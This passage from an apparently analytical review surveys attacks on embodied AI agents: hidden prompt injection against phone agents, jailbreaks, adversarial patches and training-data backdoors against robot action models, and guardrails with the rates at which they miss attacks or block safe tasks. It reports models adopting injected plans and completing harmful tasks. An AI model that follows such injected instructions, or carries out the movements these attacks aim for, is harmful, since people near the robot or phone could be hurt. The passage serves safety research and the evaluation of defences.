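Software agents on phones, which have no body, offer a comparison with embodied agents. *Invisible to Humans, Triggered by Agents* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that operates Android apps by looking at screenshots and tapping. The attacker controls one app, which displays hidden instructions when the touch pattern suggests that software is using it instead of a person. The user has given the agent a harmless order and is unlikely to see the instructions.

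The researchers checked by hand whether the agent adopted the attacker's plan and whether it carried the plan out. With GPT-4o, the agent adopted the plan in 82.5% of 40 cases and carried it out in 75.0%. With Qwen-VL-Max, the figures were 95.0% and 5.0%. Ding and colleagues attribute such gaps to weaker models' difficulty matching a plan to the screen and using tools.

Their percentages correspond to 24 openly harmful instructions and 16 that looked harmless, which makes it possible to separate caution from incompetence.

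| Model | Openly harmful (24): planned / carried out | Harmless-looking (16): planned / carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 / 16 | 15 / 14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 23 / 22 | 15 / 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 / 1 | 13 / 9 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 22 / 1 | 16 / 1 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 19 / 5 | 16 / 5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 9 / 8 | 12 / 8 |

Qwen-VL-Max failed just as badly on instructions that looked harmless, so its failures on openly harmful ones were almost certainly not due to detecting the danger. Claude rarely planned anything openly harmful, but it adopted most of the harmless-looking instructions and usually carried them out. Learning to use a phone properly would remove Qwen's protection but not Claude's.

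The gap is not simply between open and closed models, since LLaVA-OneVision is open and still carried out 16 of its 21 hijacked plans. With only 40 cases, a difference of two or three between models means little.

### Is weak ability protecting people?

Nagaraja and colleagues call the gap between attempted and completed harmful actions a possible "accidental defense". The phone results are the clearest example, and the Shawshank results also fit this explanation. In Shawshank, the three models that planned ordinary tasks best were also the three that the attack compromised most often. Li, Kang and colleagues suggest that GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-VL2 are vulnerable to the attack but plan too poorly to complete the harmful actions. Claude 3.5 plans ordinary tasks about as well as GLM-4.5, so its low compromise rate could come from poor planning, refusal or both.

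A model's weakness may also protect an agent at an earlier stage, if the model doesn't take in the text at all. Burbano and colleagues think their signs carried over to new images better on GPT-4o than on InternVL because GPT-4o reads text better. Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen3-VL's 5% to inattention rather than better judgement, and warn that a more eye-catching note might work.

Their own counts only partly support this. Qwen's explanations mentioned the note in about 24% of trials, compared with 35% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini. But when Qwen mentioned the note, it followed it only about 21% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o and 58% for Gemini. Qwen seems to have rejected many of the notes it read. These figures aren't conclusive, because they come from a keyword search of short explanations, and a model can read a note without mentioning it. GPT-5's results are also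 hard to explain by weak reading, since Chang and colleagues found that it recognised text well but still left it out of its plans.

Weak ability therefore explains only some of the low success rates. The protection it gives is also unlikely to last. The models in the phone study are old by the standards of late 2026, and developers are working hard to fix the failures that kept Qwen-VL-Max from sending the attacker's emails. Weak models also create other risks. InternVL, for example, chose the wrong roof in 22% of landing tests with no sign in view.

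The protection also depends on how much the attacker needs the agent to do. A phone agent may have to open several apps and type a message, and a household robot may have to find, grasp and carry something. A drone only has to choose the wrong one of two roofs, and its ordinary flight software can then carry out that choice.

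## Can a model that outputs movements directly be jailbroken?

Attackers can easily make some vision-language-action models (VLAs) fail, and have sometimes made one carry out a movement they chose. Researchers disagree about whether either counts as a jailbreak, because the VLAs they have tested mostly carry out harmful requests even without an attack.

### How a VLA produces a movement

A VLA adds an action decoder to the vision encoder and language model of a VLM. For a robot arm, the decoder usually outputs seven numbers at a time: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. OpenVLA, an open model that many of these attacks target, divides the range of each number into 256 steps and treats each step as a token, so it generates movements much as a chatbot generates text. π0 and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, start with random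 numbers and refine them into a smooth sequence of movements.

A VLA can't refuse in words, but it could refuse by keeping the arm still. A confused model may also keep the arm still, so a single run doesn't show whether the model refused.

Most VLAs learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, as Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey. Training minimises

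L(θ) = −Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, l).

Here l is the instruction, o₁ to oₜ are the observations so far, aₜ is what the demonstrator did at time t, and π_θ is the probability the model gives to that action. The loss falls as the model copies the demonstrator more closely. No term in the loss depends on whether the action was a good idea. Researchers have proposed adding one. SafeVLA, for example, keeps the expected amount of unsafe behaviour below a set limit during training.

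### Does any safety training survive?

A VLA starts out as a VLM, so it could inherit some safety training. *State Backdoor* (2026), which introduces an attack on VLAs, says they are typically trained to reject orders such as killing a person. Tests of open VLAs don't support this claim.

In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) gave two VLAs kitchen tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, and attached a reason to each task. In one task, the robot had to put cream cheese in a bowl, and the harmful reason was to make a dog sick. They worded each harmful reason three ways, with the harm implied, stated as a fact or announced bluntly, and wrote harmless reasons of similar length for comparison. π0.5 completed 97.1% of 175 runs with a harmless reason and 95.4% of 175 runs with a bluntly harmful one, a difference of three runs.

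The other model, a version of OpenVLA called OpenVLA-OFT, completed none of the harmful requests, but it also failed every time the reason was harmless. With no reason attached, it completed 19 of 20 runs. Its training had paired each task with one fixed instruction, and an extra sentence was enough to make it fail, so its failures on harmful requests don't show that it was safer.

These results show that π0.5 ignores the reason for a task, but the movements themselves were ordinary. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested tasks in which the objects make the movement dangerous. It paired each dangerous task with safe ones that need nearly the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray instead of a stove top, and trained four VLAs on the safe tasks only. In simulation, π0 completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones. On a real robot arm, with 100 trials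 per condition, π0 completed 46.0% and 39.6%. It completed the dangerous version of handing something to a baby (a soft mannequin) 82% of the time and the safe version 89%.

Some of the VLM's ability to recognise harm survives robot training. Karne and Balaji trained probes on the hidden states of two VLAs and the VLMs they were built from, then measured how often a probe ranked a harmful instruction above a harmless one. In the original VLMs, the probes were almost perfect. Robot training lowered the score for implied harm by 0.27 in OpenVLA-OFT and 0.20 in π0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For bluntly stated harm, the score fell by only 0.14 and 0.03. The probes may have partly detected telltale words, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.97 or more. Both VLAs were also trained further on LIBERO, so the drop may not be typical of robot training.

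A VLM's refusals can become much less common even before any robot training. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) wrote 15,401 pairs of harmful requests that were identical except that one asked for a text answer and the other asked the model to mark a point or draw a box on the image. Averaged over five VLMs, the refusal rate was 31 to 59 percentage points lower for points and boxes, depending on the kind of harm. Adding safety instructions to the prompt did not close the gap. Seven motor commands differ from a text answer much more than a point on an image does, so refusals are unlikely to survive that larger change without special training.

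Some developers try to build safety into the robot's model. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) cites Google's Gemini Robotics as an example of a model trained on written principles. The Gemini Robotics-ER model in RoboJailBench rejected most harmful goals, but it answered in text, so this result doesn't show what a model that outputs movements would do.

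### Teaching a VLA to refuse

A VLA can learn to use movement to refuse a task. Chen, Gao and colleagues generated demonstrations in which the robot starts a dangerous task, approaches the relevant area and then returns to its resting position. They trained two VLAs on equal numbers of these demonstrations and ordinary safe ones.

| Model and setting | Safe tasks completed: before / after | Dangerous tasks completed: before / after |
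|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter, simulation | 25% / 26% | 22% / 1% |
| π0, simulation | 36% / 36% | 33% / 4% |
| π0, real robot | 46.0% / 47.4% | 39.6% / 0.4% |

The new training barely affected performance on safe tasks, so the robots had not simply become less capable. The remaining failures in simulation were mostly on pairs of tasks that look or sound alike, which suggests that the models learned to recognise particular dangerous situations more than danger in general. A reworded instruction or an unfamiliar object might therefore get past the training, which would be a jailbreak by any definition because it would defeat a learned refusal.

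### Two meanings of "jailbreak"

Some researchers use "jailbreak" only for attacks that get round a model's safety constraints. *State Backdoor* and *FlowHijack* (2026), another paper on backdoors, both define the word this way. They call attacks that disturb the model's input to make it fail "adversarial attacks". *State Backdoor* also counts attacks that steer the robot towards a particular undesired behaviour as adversarial.

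Others count any harmful movement that an attacker chooses. Under the heading "semantic jailbreaks", Li, Yin and colleagues include a search for extra words δ that minimises

Eₒ[ℓ(π_θ(o, p ⊕ δ), u)],

where o is the observation, p is the original instruction, u is the harmful action the attacker wants, and ℓ measures how far the model's action is from u. The formula contains nothing about refusal, so the attack would be the same on a model that never refuses. The survey also lists RoboPAIR and BadRobot as semantic jailbreaks of VLAs. They mainly attacked planners that write text or commands, so they don't show that VLAs have refusals to overcome.

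The argument for the broad meaning of "jailbreak" is that a person hit by a robot arm is hurt just as badly whether or not the model would normally have refused. But the narrow meaning separates attacks that need different remedies, since refusal training doesn't help against attacks like ADVEDM, which contain no harmful request.

The two meanings also require different measurements. To show that an attack defeats a safety rule, a researcher has to find requests that the robot refuses when asked plainly, then measure how many it carries out under attack. This is hardly possible with π0.5, which failed only 8 of the 175 tasks when given a bluntly harmful reason. It failed 5 of the 175 when given a harmless one, so most or all of the 8 failures were probably ordinary mistakes rather than refusals.

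To show that an attacker chose the harm, a researcher has to specify the movement in advance and check whether the robot performs it. How often the robot carries out plain harmful requests also matters. In HazardArena, π0 completed dangerous tasks almost as often as safe ones before refusal training. If the two kinds of task are equally difficult, a perfect jailbreak would raise the completion rate for dangerous tasks by only about three percentage points for an attacker who could already give the robot orders. An attack would matter more if the attacker could only add something to another person's instruction or to the camera image.

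Either measurement can be misleading if it counts only final outcomes, because a robot may drop the power bank just before reaching the stove. Chen, Gao and colleagues therefore record three stages: the robot's hand comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object, the robot reaches a position from which harm is imminent, and the harm occurs. When told to insert an object into a power outlet, the model NORA succeeded in 34% of runs and VLA-Adapter in 36%. But NORA reached the position just before harm in 62% of runs, compared with 46% for VLA-Adapter. Counting only completed harm would make NORA look slightly safer, although the difference came mostly from NORA failing more often at the last step.

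### Text attacks and printed patches

In 2025, Eliot Jones, Alexander Robey and colleagues adapted GCG, the gradient-based chatbot attack, to VLAs. Their attack adds words to the user's instruction to produce a specific wrong action. *VLA-Risk*, a benchmark discussed below, credits them with showing that a single change to the text at the start of a task can control a robot's actions for a long time. The attacker chooses the robot's movement rather than just making it fail. But that movement isn't necessarily harmful, since moving the arm to the left, for example, might hit someone or might do nothing.

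Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, attack the camera image instead. They compute a coloured patch, digital or physical, that makes the robot's action differ as much as possible from the correct one. Any sufficiently wrong movement satisfies this objective, so the attacker doesn't control which one the robot makes. Wang, Han and colleagues also design a patch that steers the robot towards a chosen action.

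*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested these attacks and several others on three VLAs in LIBERO. The table gives average success rates over four sets of tasks.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text attack by Jones, Robey and colleagues | Instruction | 79.05% | 6.92% | 0.00% |
| Patch that maximises the error in the action | Image | 100.00% | 39.45% | not tested |
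| Patch that steers towards a chosen action | Image | 100.00% | 54.65% | 24.75% |
| FreezeVLA, which stops the robot from moving | Image | 95.40% | 73.32% | 59.80% |
| BackdoorVLA | Training data | 75.35% | 51.63% | 48.23% |

For both patches, Li, Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the robot didn't complete its task. This measure includes failures that would have happened without a patch. It also doesn't track which action the robot performed, so the steering patch's 100% success rate doesn't show how often the robot performed the chosen action.

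Results on OpenVLA are a poor guide to other VLAs. The text attack succeeded in about 80% of attempts on OpenVLA and in none on π0-fast, a version of π0 that encodes movements as compressed tokens. The two models turn movements into tokens in different ways, which may explain part of the difference, since the attack has to find words that make particular action tokens more likely.

Li, Zhao and colleagues' BackdoorVLA attack provides the clearest evidence that an attacker can choose what a VLA does. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot carried out the whole sequence of actions the attacker specified. The attack succeeded 50% of the time on a real robot arm running π0-fast. However, it is not a jailbreak, because the attacker has to tamper with the training data. It also did not test harm, since the two target tasks were putting fried chicken in a bin and putting it on a plate.

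Li, Zhao and colleagues conclude that earlier attacks on VLAs mostly caused failure or freezing, and that researchers had hardly studied attacks that produce a long sequence of actions chosen by the attacker. A robot that freezes while holding a hot pan or drops a knife may still hurt someone, but the attacker has little control over whether that happens.

### When failure counts as success

Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Fails*, tested a wider range of attacks on an OpenVLA model trained for LIBERO. They changed the instruction, the image or both, and ran each task five times. They measured the failure rate, which is the share of tasks not completed.

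A patch on the robot's arm caused failure in every run. Attacks on both image and text caused failure 96% to 100% of the time. They aim to break the connection between words and the objects they refer to by changing how closely the model's representation of each word matches its representation of each part of the image. Two much cruder attacks were also effective. Adding a string of random code to the instruction caused failure 82% of the time and speckling the image with black and white dots did so 85% of the time, though neither lets the attacker choose what the robot does instead.

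One of the text attacks does call for a specific harm. Its prompt gives the robot a hostile role and instructs it to overturn the table instead of doing its task. The failure rate was 41%, but any failure counts, including missing the bowl the robot was supposed to pick up, so the rate doesn't show how often the robot overturned the table or even tried to.

*VLA-Risk* is a benchmark of 296 scenarios and 3,784 episodes covering robot arms and driving. Its attacks either put misleading words in the image or slightly change the instruction to make it impossible, such as by asking for a "red blue cup". The average attack success rate was 38.91% for images and 63.99% for instructions, so the paper concludes that changes to instructions are more damaging.

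That conclusion doesn't follow, because the two rates for robot arms measure opposite things. If S is the robot's success rate on ordinary tasks and S′ is its success rate under attack, they are:

- (S − S′)/S for images, so the attack succeeds when the robot fails.
- S′/S for instructions, so the attack succeeds when the robot carries on with its task.

OpenVLA's success rate on one set of tasks fell from 72.5% to 31.0% with misleading words in the image, which gives an attack success rate of 57%. With impossible instructions, the robot's success rate fell only to 55.0%, yet the attack success rate was higher, at 76%. If the robot ignored the contradiction in the instructions and picked up a cup as usual every time, the attack would score 100%, although nothing bad had happened.

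Carrying on with an impossible instruction can be a safety problem. The paper gives the example of a robot told to put a glass cup in the dishwasher when only a paper one is available. But the benchmark mostly measures whether robots get confused or fail to notice contradictions, not whether an attacker can make them do a specific harmful thing. For driving, it measures how much further the predicted path strays from the correct one. The average error rose from 1.09 metres to as much as 1.69 metres, which could cause a crash or be harmless, depending on what is beside the road.

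### World action models

A world action model predicts both how the scene will change and how the robot should move. If asked to pour water, it might generate the matching arm movements along with a video of the next few seconds, in which the cup tilts and the water falls. In principle, a model that predicts water landing on a laptop could use that prediction to decide not to pour, but it would need training or a separate check to do so.

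*JailWAM*, which first appeared in April 2026, is the first framework for jailbreaking these models, according to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who developed *JailWAM*. A language model writes instructions that describe dangerous manoeuvres. The target model predicts the robot's movements for each one, and the framework draws the predicted path as a chart. A small VLM trained for the purpose then gives the path one of three ratings:

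- **0, safety compliance:** the movement is safe.
- **1, motion failure:** the robot gets stuck or repeats the same movements, for example.
- **2, catastrophic risk:** the robot swings its arm erratically or hits something.

Instructions rated 1 or 2 go on to a full simulation, and people judge the result. Either rating then counts as a successful jailbreak, so a robot that gets stuck counts as much as one that hits something. The first check saves time but can miss dangers that develop as the robot reacts to its surroundings. In one test, it missed 6 of the 23 instructions that led to unsafe behaviour.

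The table shows the share of runs that people judged unsafe. The "chat template" column gives results for ordinary tasks placed inside jailbreak templates written for chatbots.

| Model | Simulator | Ordinary task | Chat template | JailWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | RoboTwin | 1.60% | 4.20% | 84.20% |
| Light-WAM | RoboTwin | 1.56% | 11.56% | 71.20% |
| Image-WAM | RoboTwin | 1.08% | 10.84% | 70.20% |
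| X-WAM | RoboTwin | 0.48% | 10.32% | 23.00% |
| X-VLA (a VLA) | RoboTwin | 2.04% | 11.76% | 79.28% |
| Cosmos-Policy | LIBERO | 0.60% | 4.60% | 46.50% |
| π0.5 (a VLA) | LIBERO | 0.80% | 2.20% | 5.00% |

Every successful attack in LIBERO was a motion failure, and none was a catastrophic risk. Liu, Wang and colleagues do not divide the RoboTwin results this way, so the headline figure of 84.20% could be mostly collisions or mostly robots getting stuck. They show examples of both. They also do not measure whether the robot performed the manoeuvre that the instruction described.

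It is also unclear what, if anything, the attack overcomes. The instructions openly describe dangerous movements, so they are close to plain harmful requests, and the other columns use only harmless tasks. JailWAM worked nearly as well on X-VLA, which doesn't predict future scenes, as on LingBot-VA, so the weakness is not specific to world action models. Both models may attempt whatever movement someone describes, or behave erratically when an instruction is unlike those in their training.

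π0.5 shows how much the definition matters. JailWAM succeeded on it in only 5% of runs, which looks like strong resistance to jailbreaks. Yet in the same simulated benchmark, it completed over 95% of Karne and Balaji's tasks when the instruction bluntly announced a harmful purpose. JailWAM asks for unusual manoeuvres that π0.5 may ignore or be unable to perform, whereas Karne and Balaji asked for movements it had already learned.

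## Do defences built for chat models protect embodied agents?

Defences built for chat models help, but many attacks still cause harm. Llama Guard 3 Vision is a classifier made to moderate conversations about images. In the October 2026 simulator test by Wang and colleagues, it cut the share of attacks that ended in harm from 48% to 20% when it read only the instruction, and it wrongly blocked under 3% of safe tasks. RoboSafe, a guardrail made for robots, cut the share to 6% but blocked 91% of safe tasks.

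### Where a check can sit

A guardrail can check the instruction before planning, the finished plan, or each action just before the robot performs it. Later checks have more information but take longer to stop anything.

Suppose someone tells a robot to empty a glass over a desk with a laptop on it. A check before planning has only the instruction and perhaps a camera image, so it must rely on a prediction of what the robot will do. A check on the plan can use the planned steps, including the pour. A check before each action can also use the current state of the room, such as whether the glass still has water in it. By the time this check runs on the pour, the robot has already fetched the glass. That is harmless here, but in other tasks an early step may have done the damage.

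Wang and colleagues measured how long each guardrail took to stop an attack, as a share of the time the unguarded agent spent on the same task. Llama Guard, which read only text, took 2% to 6% of that time when it ran before planning, depending on the attack, and 30% to 88% when it checked the plan, because it had to wait for the planner to finish. RoboSafe checks every action, and its checks are slow enough that it took 86% to 261%, sometimes longer than the unguarded agent spent on the whole task.

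Of the 15 guardrails in the catalogue, only RoboSafe and AgentSpec check individual actions. This is a problem for VLAs, which have no plan to check. In the test, even these two inspected named commands, such as "pick up", rather than a VLA's raw movements.

### Six guardrails on the same agent

To compare guardrails fairly, Wang and colleagues attached six of them in turn to the same household agent. Besides the 300 hazardous tasks, which they disguised with the five attacks, they gave it 300 safe ones, and they ran everything with both planners. The guardrails work quite differently:

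- **Llama Guard 3 Vision** is a single classifier that labels its input safe or unsafe.
- **EMBGuard** is also a classifier, but its developers trained it to recognise hazards for embodied agents.
- **MADRA** has several language-model agents debate whether an instruction is safe before planning starts.
- **RoboGuard** turns safety rules into logical conditions and asks for a new plan if the current one breaks any of them.
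- **AgentSpec** compares each action with fixed rules and runs no language model, so it adds practically no delay.
- **RoboSafe** has a language model produce small executable checks. According to *RoboSafe* (2025), these look back over recent steps as well as ahead to the next action, to catch dangers that depend on order or timing.

The table covers the versions that read only text. "Missed" is the percentage of attacks in which the guardrail never intervened, and "harm" is the percentage that ended in the harmful outcome.

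| Guardrail and what it checks | GPT-4o: missed / harm | DeepSeek-V3.2: missed / harm | DeepSeek-V3.2: safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | – / 47.74 | – / 41.91 | – |
| RoboSafe, each action | 7.24 / 5.75 | 22.54 / 15.07 | 74.92 |
| MADRA, instruction | 22.08 / 13.41 | 47.91 / 24.60 | 5.67 |
| EMBGuard, plan | 38.04 / 19.62 | 40.29 / 18.21 | 26.76 |
| EMBGuard, instruction | 33.07 / 19.72 | 32.06 / 17.47 | 18.06 |
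| Llama Guard, instruction | 40.00 / 20.10 | 40.31 / 17.69 | 2.68 |
| Llama Guard, plan | 44.42 / 21.18 | 48.33 / 20.17 | 18.39 |
| RoboGuard, plan | 82.05 / 23.85 | 92.67 / 23.70 | 3.34 |
| AgentSpec, each action | 80.47 / 35.55 | 79.86 / 31.56 | 3.68 |

Every guardrail reduced harm on both planners. The reductions are smaller than one might expect from the detection rates, because about half of the attacks fail even without a guardrail. Llama Guard's instruction check stopped 60% of attacks on the GPT-4o agent but lowered the harm rate by only 28 percentage points.

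When the two classifiers checked instructions, the agent did almost exactly as much harm with the one built for chat as with the one built for robots. The chat classifier wrongly blocked 2.68% of safe tasks, compared with 18.06% for the robot classifier. In this comparison, training a classifier on physical hazards made it stricter without making the agent much safer.

Llama Guard's result may overstate its ability to detect danger, though. The hazardous instructions came with jailbreak wording, while the safe ones were plain, so a classifier could do well by detecting that wording instead of the danger. Llama Guard missed only 15% of RoboPAIR's prompts on the GPT-4o agent, but 67% of the instructions that described the harmful act in innocent terms. Running the safe tasks inside the same jailbreak templates would show how much of its success comes from detecting danger.

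Both classifiers raised more false alarms when they checked the plan instead of the instruction. Wang and colleagues suggest that the verbs in a detailed plan look riskier out of context. This seems plausible, since "slice" and "break" describe ordinary kitchen work for a robot but stand out in a chat.

MADRA was the second most protective guardrail with GPT-4o but only middling with DeepSeek-V3.2. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to attacks that adapt to the planner. RoboPAIR does adapt, but this explanation doesn't fit BadRobot's role-play, which is a fixed template. MADRA's miss rate on it also doubled, from 30% to 61%, while Llama Guard's hardly changed. Perhaps MADRA's debaters ran on the same model as the planner, in which case changing the planner also changed the guardrail.

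### RoboSafe and the cost of blocking almost everything

With GPT-4o as the planner, RoboSafe intervened in 92.76% of attacks and 91.00% of safe tasks. It hardly distinguished between them. A guardrail that blocked 91% of instructions at random would be expected to leave a harm rate of about

47.74% × (1 − 0.91) = 4.3%,

which is slightly better than RoboSafe's 5.75%. With DeepSeek-V3.2 it intervened in 77.46% of attacks and 74.92% of safe tasks, and random blocking at the lower rate would have left about 10.5% harm, compared with the actual 15.07%.

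RoboSafe's false alarms suggest that its defence is strong simply because it stops nearly everything. Wang and colleagues instead credit its position, since a check just before an action can catch what earlier checks missed. But AgentSpec checks at the same point and was the least protective guardrail in the test, so position can't be the main reason.

With RoboSafe, the GPT-4o agent's completion rate on safe tasks fell from about 65% to 11.33%. RoboSafe intervened in all but 9% of these tasks, so the agent must have completed a few despite an intervention. RoboSafe can suggest corrective actions instead of just stopping the agent, but these evidently helped it complete very few tasks.

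*RoboSafe* reports a 36.8% reduction in risk and a test on a real robot arm, so the guardrail may work better in the settings its developers chose. Wang and colleagues blame the false alarms on oversensitive checks written by the language model. If they are right, a different model or different instructions for writing the checks might reduce the false alarms considerably.

False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 instructions to a household robot is an attack, an invented figure that is probably too high for most homes. At the rates measured with GPT-4o, Llama Guard would wrongly block about 27 of the other 999 instructions, and RoboSafe would block about 909. The owner would switch RoboSafe off within a day and lose its protection.

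RoboSafe is also slow. It added an average of 22.81 seconds of processing time to each safe task, compared with 9.72 seconds for MADRA, 7.59 for RoboGuard and under a second for either classifier. That delay is tolerable when a robot is tidying a shelf, but not when it is moving near people.

Wang and colleagues also ranked the guardrails by averaging two scores for defence, two for usefulness and one for speed. Llama Guard, when used to check instructions, came first and RoboSafe came last with both planners. The ranking depends on weighting all five scores equally, but a factory that uses a robot near dangerous machinery might accept many more false alarms than a household would.

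### Why a camera image made the classifiers worse

Surprisingly, the classifiers Llama Guard and EMBGuard both let more attacks through when Wang and colleagues gave them the robot's camera image along with the text, instead of the text alone. The table shows the change for the GPT-4o agent.

| Classifier and what it checks | Attacks missed: text / with image | Harm: text / with image | Safe tasks blocked: text / with image |
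|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, instruction | 40.00% / 54.46% | 20.10% / 28.55% | 2.68% / 1.67% |
| Llama Guard, plan | 44.42% / 66.11% | 21.18% / 34.11% | 21.67% / 11.71% |
| EMBGuard, instruction | 33.07% / 64.07% | 19.72% / 32.37% | not given |
| EMBGuard, plan | 38.04% / 66.23% | 19.62% / 31.15% | 31.10% / 19.40% |

EMBGuard's miss rate nearly doubled when it checked instructions, so training for embodied agents did not prevent the problem. The chat-trained classifier was no worse affected.

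Wang and colleagues suggest that the ordinary furniture and kitchenware filling most of the camera image dilute the danger signal in the text and push the classifier towards "safe". They did not test this. One could test it by replacing the camera image with a blank picture or a photograph of an unrelated room. If the effect is the same whatever the picture shows, the household content is not the cause.

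The DeepSeek-V3.2 results show the same pattern, but they are weaker confirmation than they look. A classifier that checks instructions gets nearly the same input whichever planner follows it, so much of the second experiment repeats the first.

The image also reduced false alarms, so it may mostly have made the classifiers more lenient. To find out whether it made them worse at telling dangerous tasks from safe ones, researchers would have to adjust the versions with and without the image until both blocked the same share of safe tasks, then compare how many attacks each missed.

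This test also favours text because its instructions describe the dangerous act in detail, so a picture of the kitchen adds little. A camera should matter more when the instruction sounds harmless and the danger is in the room, like the laptop on the desk. *EgoSafetyBench* (Panpatil, Singh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation by using first-person video to test VLMs as safety guards.

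### RoboGuard turns rules into checks on a plan

RoboGuard comes from several of the researchers who developed RoboPAIR. It starts from general safety rules written in advance and a map of the objects and places around the robot. A language model uses the map to turn the rules into conditions for that particular scene, in a notation called temporal logic, which can express what must always, never or eventually happen. For instance, a rule against damaging electronics could become, in a room with a laptop,

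G ¬pour(laptop),

where G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not". RoboGuard then checks the robot's plan against the conditions. If a step breaks one, the planner receives the violation and tries again.

This design is attractive because checking the conditions, once they exist, is a matter of logic. A persuasive story around the instruction cannot change whether the plan includes pouring something over the laptop. The weak points come earlier, in writing the conditions and in turning the instruction into steps that the conditions can describe.

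Wang and colleagues found that RoboGuard missed 82.05% of attacks on the GPT-4o agent but halved the harm, from 47.74% to 23.85%. They attribute the reduction to replanning, which they think steers the agent away from harm even when RoboGuard does not detect a violation at first. But RoboGuard asks for a new plan only after it has detected a violation, and they define a missed attack as one in which the guardrail never intervened.

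The numbers don't fit the explanation either. RoboGuard intervened in 17.95% of attacks, so its interventions could have lowered the harm rate by at most 17.95 percentage points, but the rate fell by 23.89 points. The mismatch is larger with DeepSeek-V3.2, where RoboGuard intervened in 7.33% of attacks and the harm rate fell by 18.21 points.

The benchmark may have recorded an attack as missed if RoboGuard rejected the first plan and then accepted a revised one. If so, RoboGuard detects many more attacks than its miss rate suggests. Alternatively, attaching RoboGuard may have changed how the agent planned. The harm rate is the safer figure to rely on because it depends on what happened in the simulated room, not on how the software counts interventions.

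### A safety prompt and words lost in translation

In RoboJailBench, Yeke and colleagues compared RoboGuard with a much simpler defence, a safety prompt from Google researchers placed before the user's instruction. They again used Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. The table gives the percentage of harmful goals accepted, averaged over the six image sets.

| Attack | No defence | Google's prompt | RoboGuard |
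|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless rewording | 75.6 | 72.1 | 75.6 |
| RoboPAIR | 56.7 | 53.8 | 35.9 |
| Role-play | 21.6 | 8.5 | 19.1 |
| Safety misalignment | 9.0 | 2.0 | 9.0 |

Averaged over the four attacks, acceptance fell from about 41% to 34% with the prompt and 35% with RoboGuard. Yeke and colleagues regard the two defences as tied, though they help against different attacks. The prompt more than halved acceptance of role-play, while RoboGuard was much more effective than the prompt against RoboPAIR. Neither helped much against harmless rewording, and RoboGuard did not change that attack's success rate on any of the six image sets.

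The prompt's effect also varied by setting. On Robo2VLM, a set of images from robot arms, it cut the average acceptance rate from 19% to 5%. On driving images, the average rose from 42.5% to 45.5% because acceptance of RoboPAIR's prompts went up from 70% to 82%.

Yeke and colleagues found one reason for RoboGuard's limited effect. Before RoboGuard can check an instruction, software has to translate it into the robot's commands, and words such as "boiling" and "violently" can be lost. An order to hand someone a cup violently might become the same command as an order to hand it over gently, because the robot's command list has no adverbs. A chat classifier reading the original instruction would at least have the word "violently" in its input.

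This suggests checking both the instruction and the plan, because the instruction may specify a force or temperature that the plan omits, and the plan specifies which objects the robot will use, which the instruction may not.

Unlike most other defences, RoboGuard also needs rules and a map for each scene. Yeke and colleagues had to supply these for still images from six sources and describe this as a best effort, so better maps might have produced better results.

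Their usefulness scores are harder to trust. Acceptance of harmless goals rose from about 94% with no defence to 100% with RoboGuard on every image set, but a guardrail that can only reject plans can't make a model accept more of them. The scoring may have counted RoboGuard's verdict and ignored the model's own refusals. The undefended model had also accepted more than 94% in the earlier test without attacks, so some of the apparent gain is variation between runs. The scores suggest that neither defence caused many false alarms, but they don't show that either one made the robot more useful.

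### Rewriting the agent's reasoning before it plans

Many agents write a short piece of reasoning about what to do, then plan from it. AGENTSAFE includes its own defence, SAFE-AUDIT, which sends this reasoning to GPT-4o. GPT-4o rewrites the reasoning as a refusal if it leads towards harm, adds suggestions if it is safe but could be better, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The agent then plans from the result.

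In the laptop example, the agent might write that it should fetch a cup, fill it and pour it over the keyboard. After the audit, the planner would start from a statement that it should not damage the laptop. The audit happens before the planner breaks the harmful goal into innocent-looking steps.

According to one summary of Liu and colleagues' CVPR 2026 paper, the SAFE-AUDIT defence had encouraging results. With it, instructions that would damage the robot's surroundings led, on average, to a valid plan 3.52% of the time and to execution 0.48% of the time. The Doubao model's refusal rate rose to 80.04%. The completion rate on ordinary tasks rose by an average of 2.22%, whereas ThinkSafe, an earlier defence that adds safety checks to the agent's prompt, lowered it by as much as 14.96%. These figures are secondhand, and the paper's supplement has detailed results for the attacks but none for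 the defence.

The refusal figure needs care because GPT-4o scores refusals from the agent's reasoning, according to the supplement by Liu and colleagues. With SAFE-AUDIT on, GPT-4o also writes some of that reasoning, so it may be scoring refusals it wrote itself. The execution rate is better evidence because the simulator checks it.

If the results hold up, SAFE-AUDIT avoids much of the trade-off that hurts RoboSafe. An auditor that can improve safe plans can help with ordinary tasks, whereas a guardrail that can only block will at best leave performance on them unchanged. SAFE-AUDIT does require an extra call to a large model before planning. For software agents, *Think Twice Before You Act* does the same job with a small model trained on pairs of safe and unsafe reasoning. Neither approach suits a VLA that outputs no reasoning.

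### Guardrails or a safer model?

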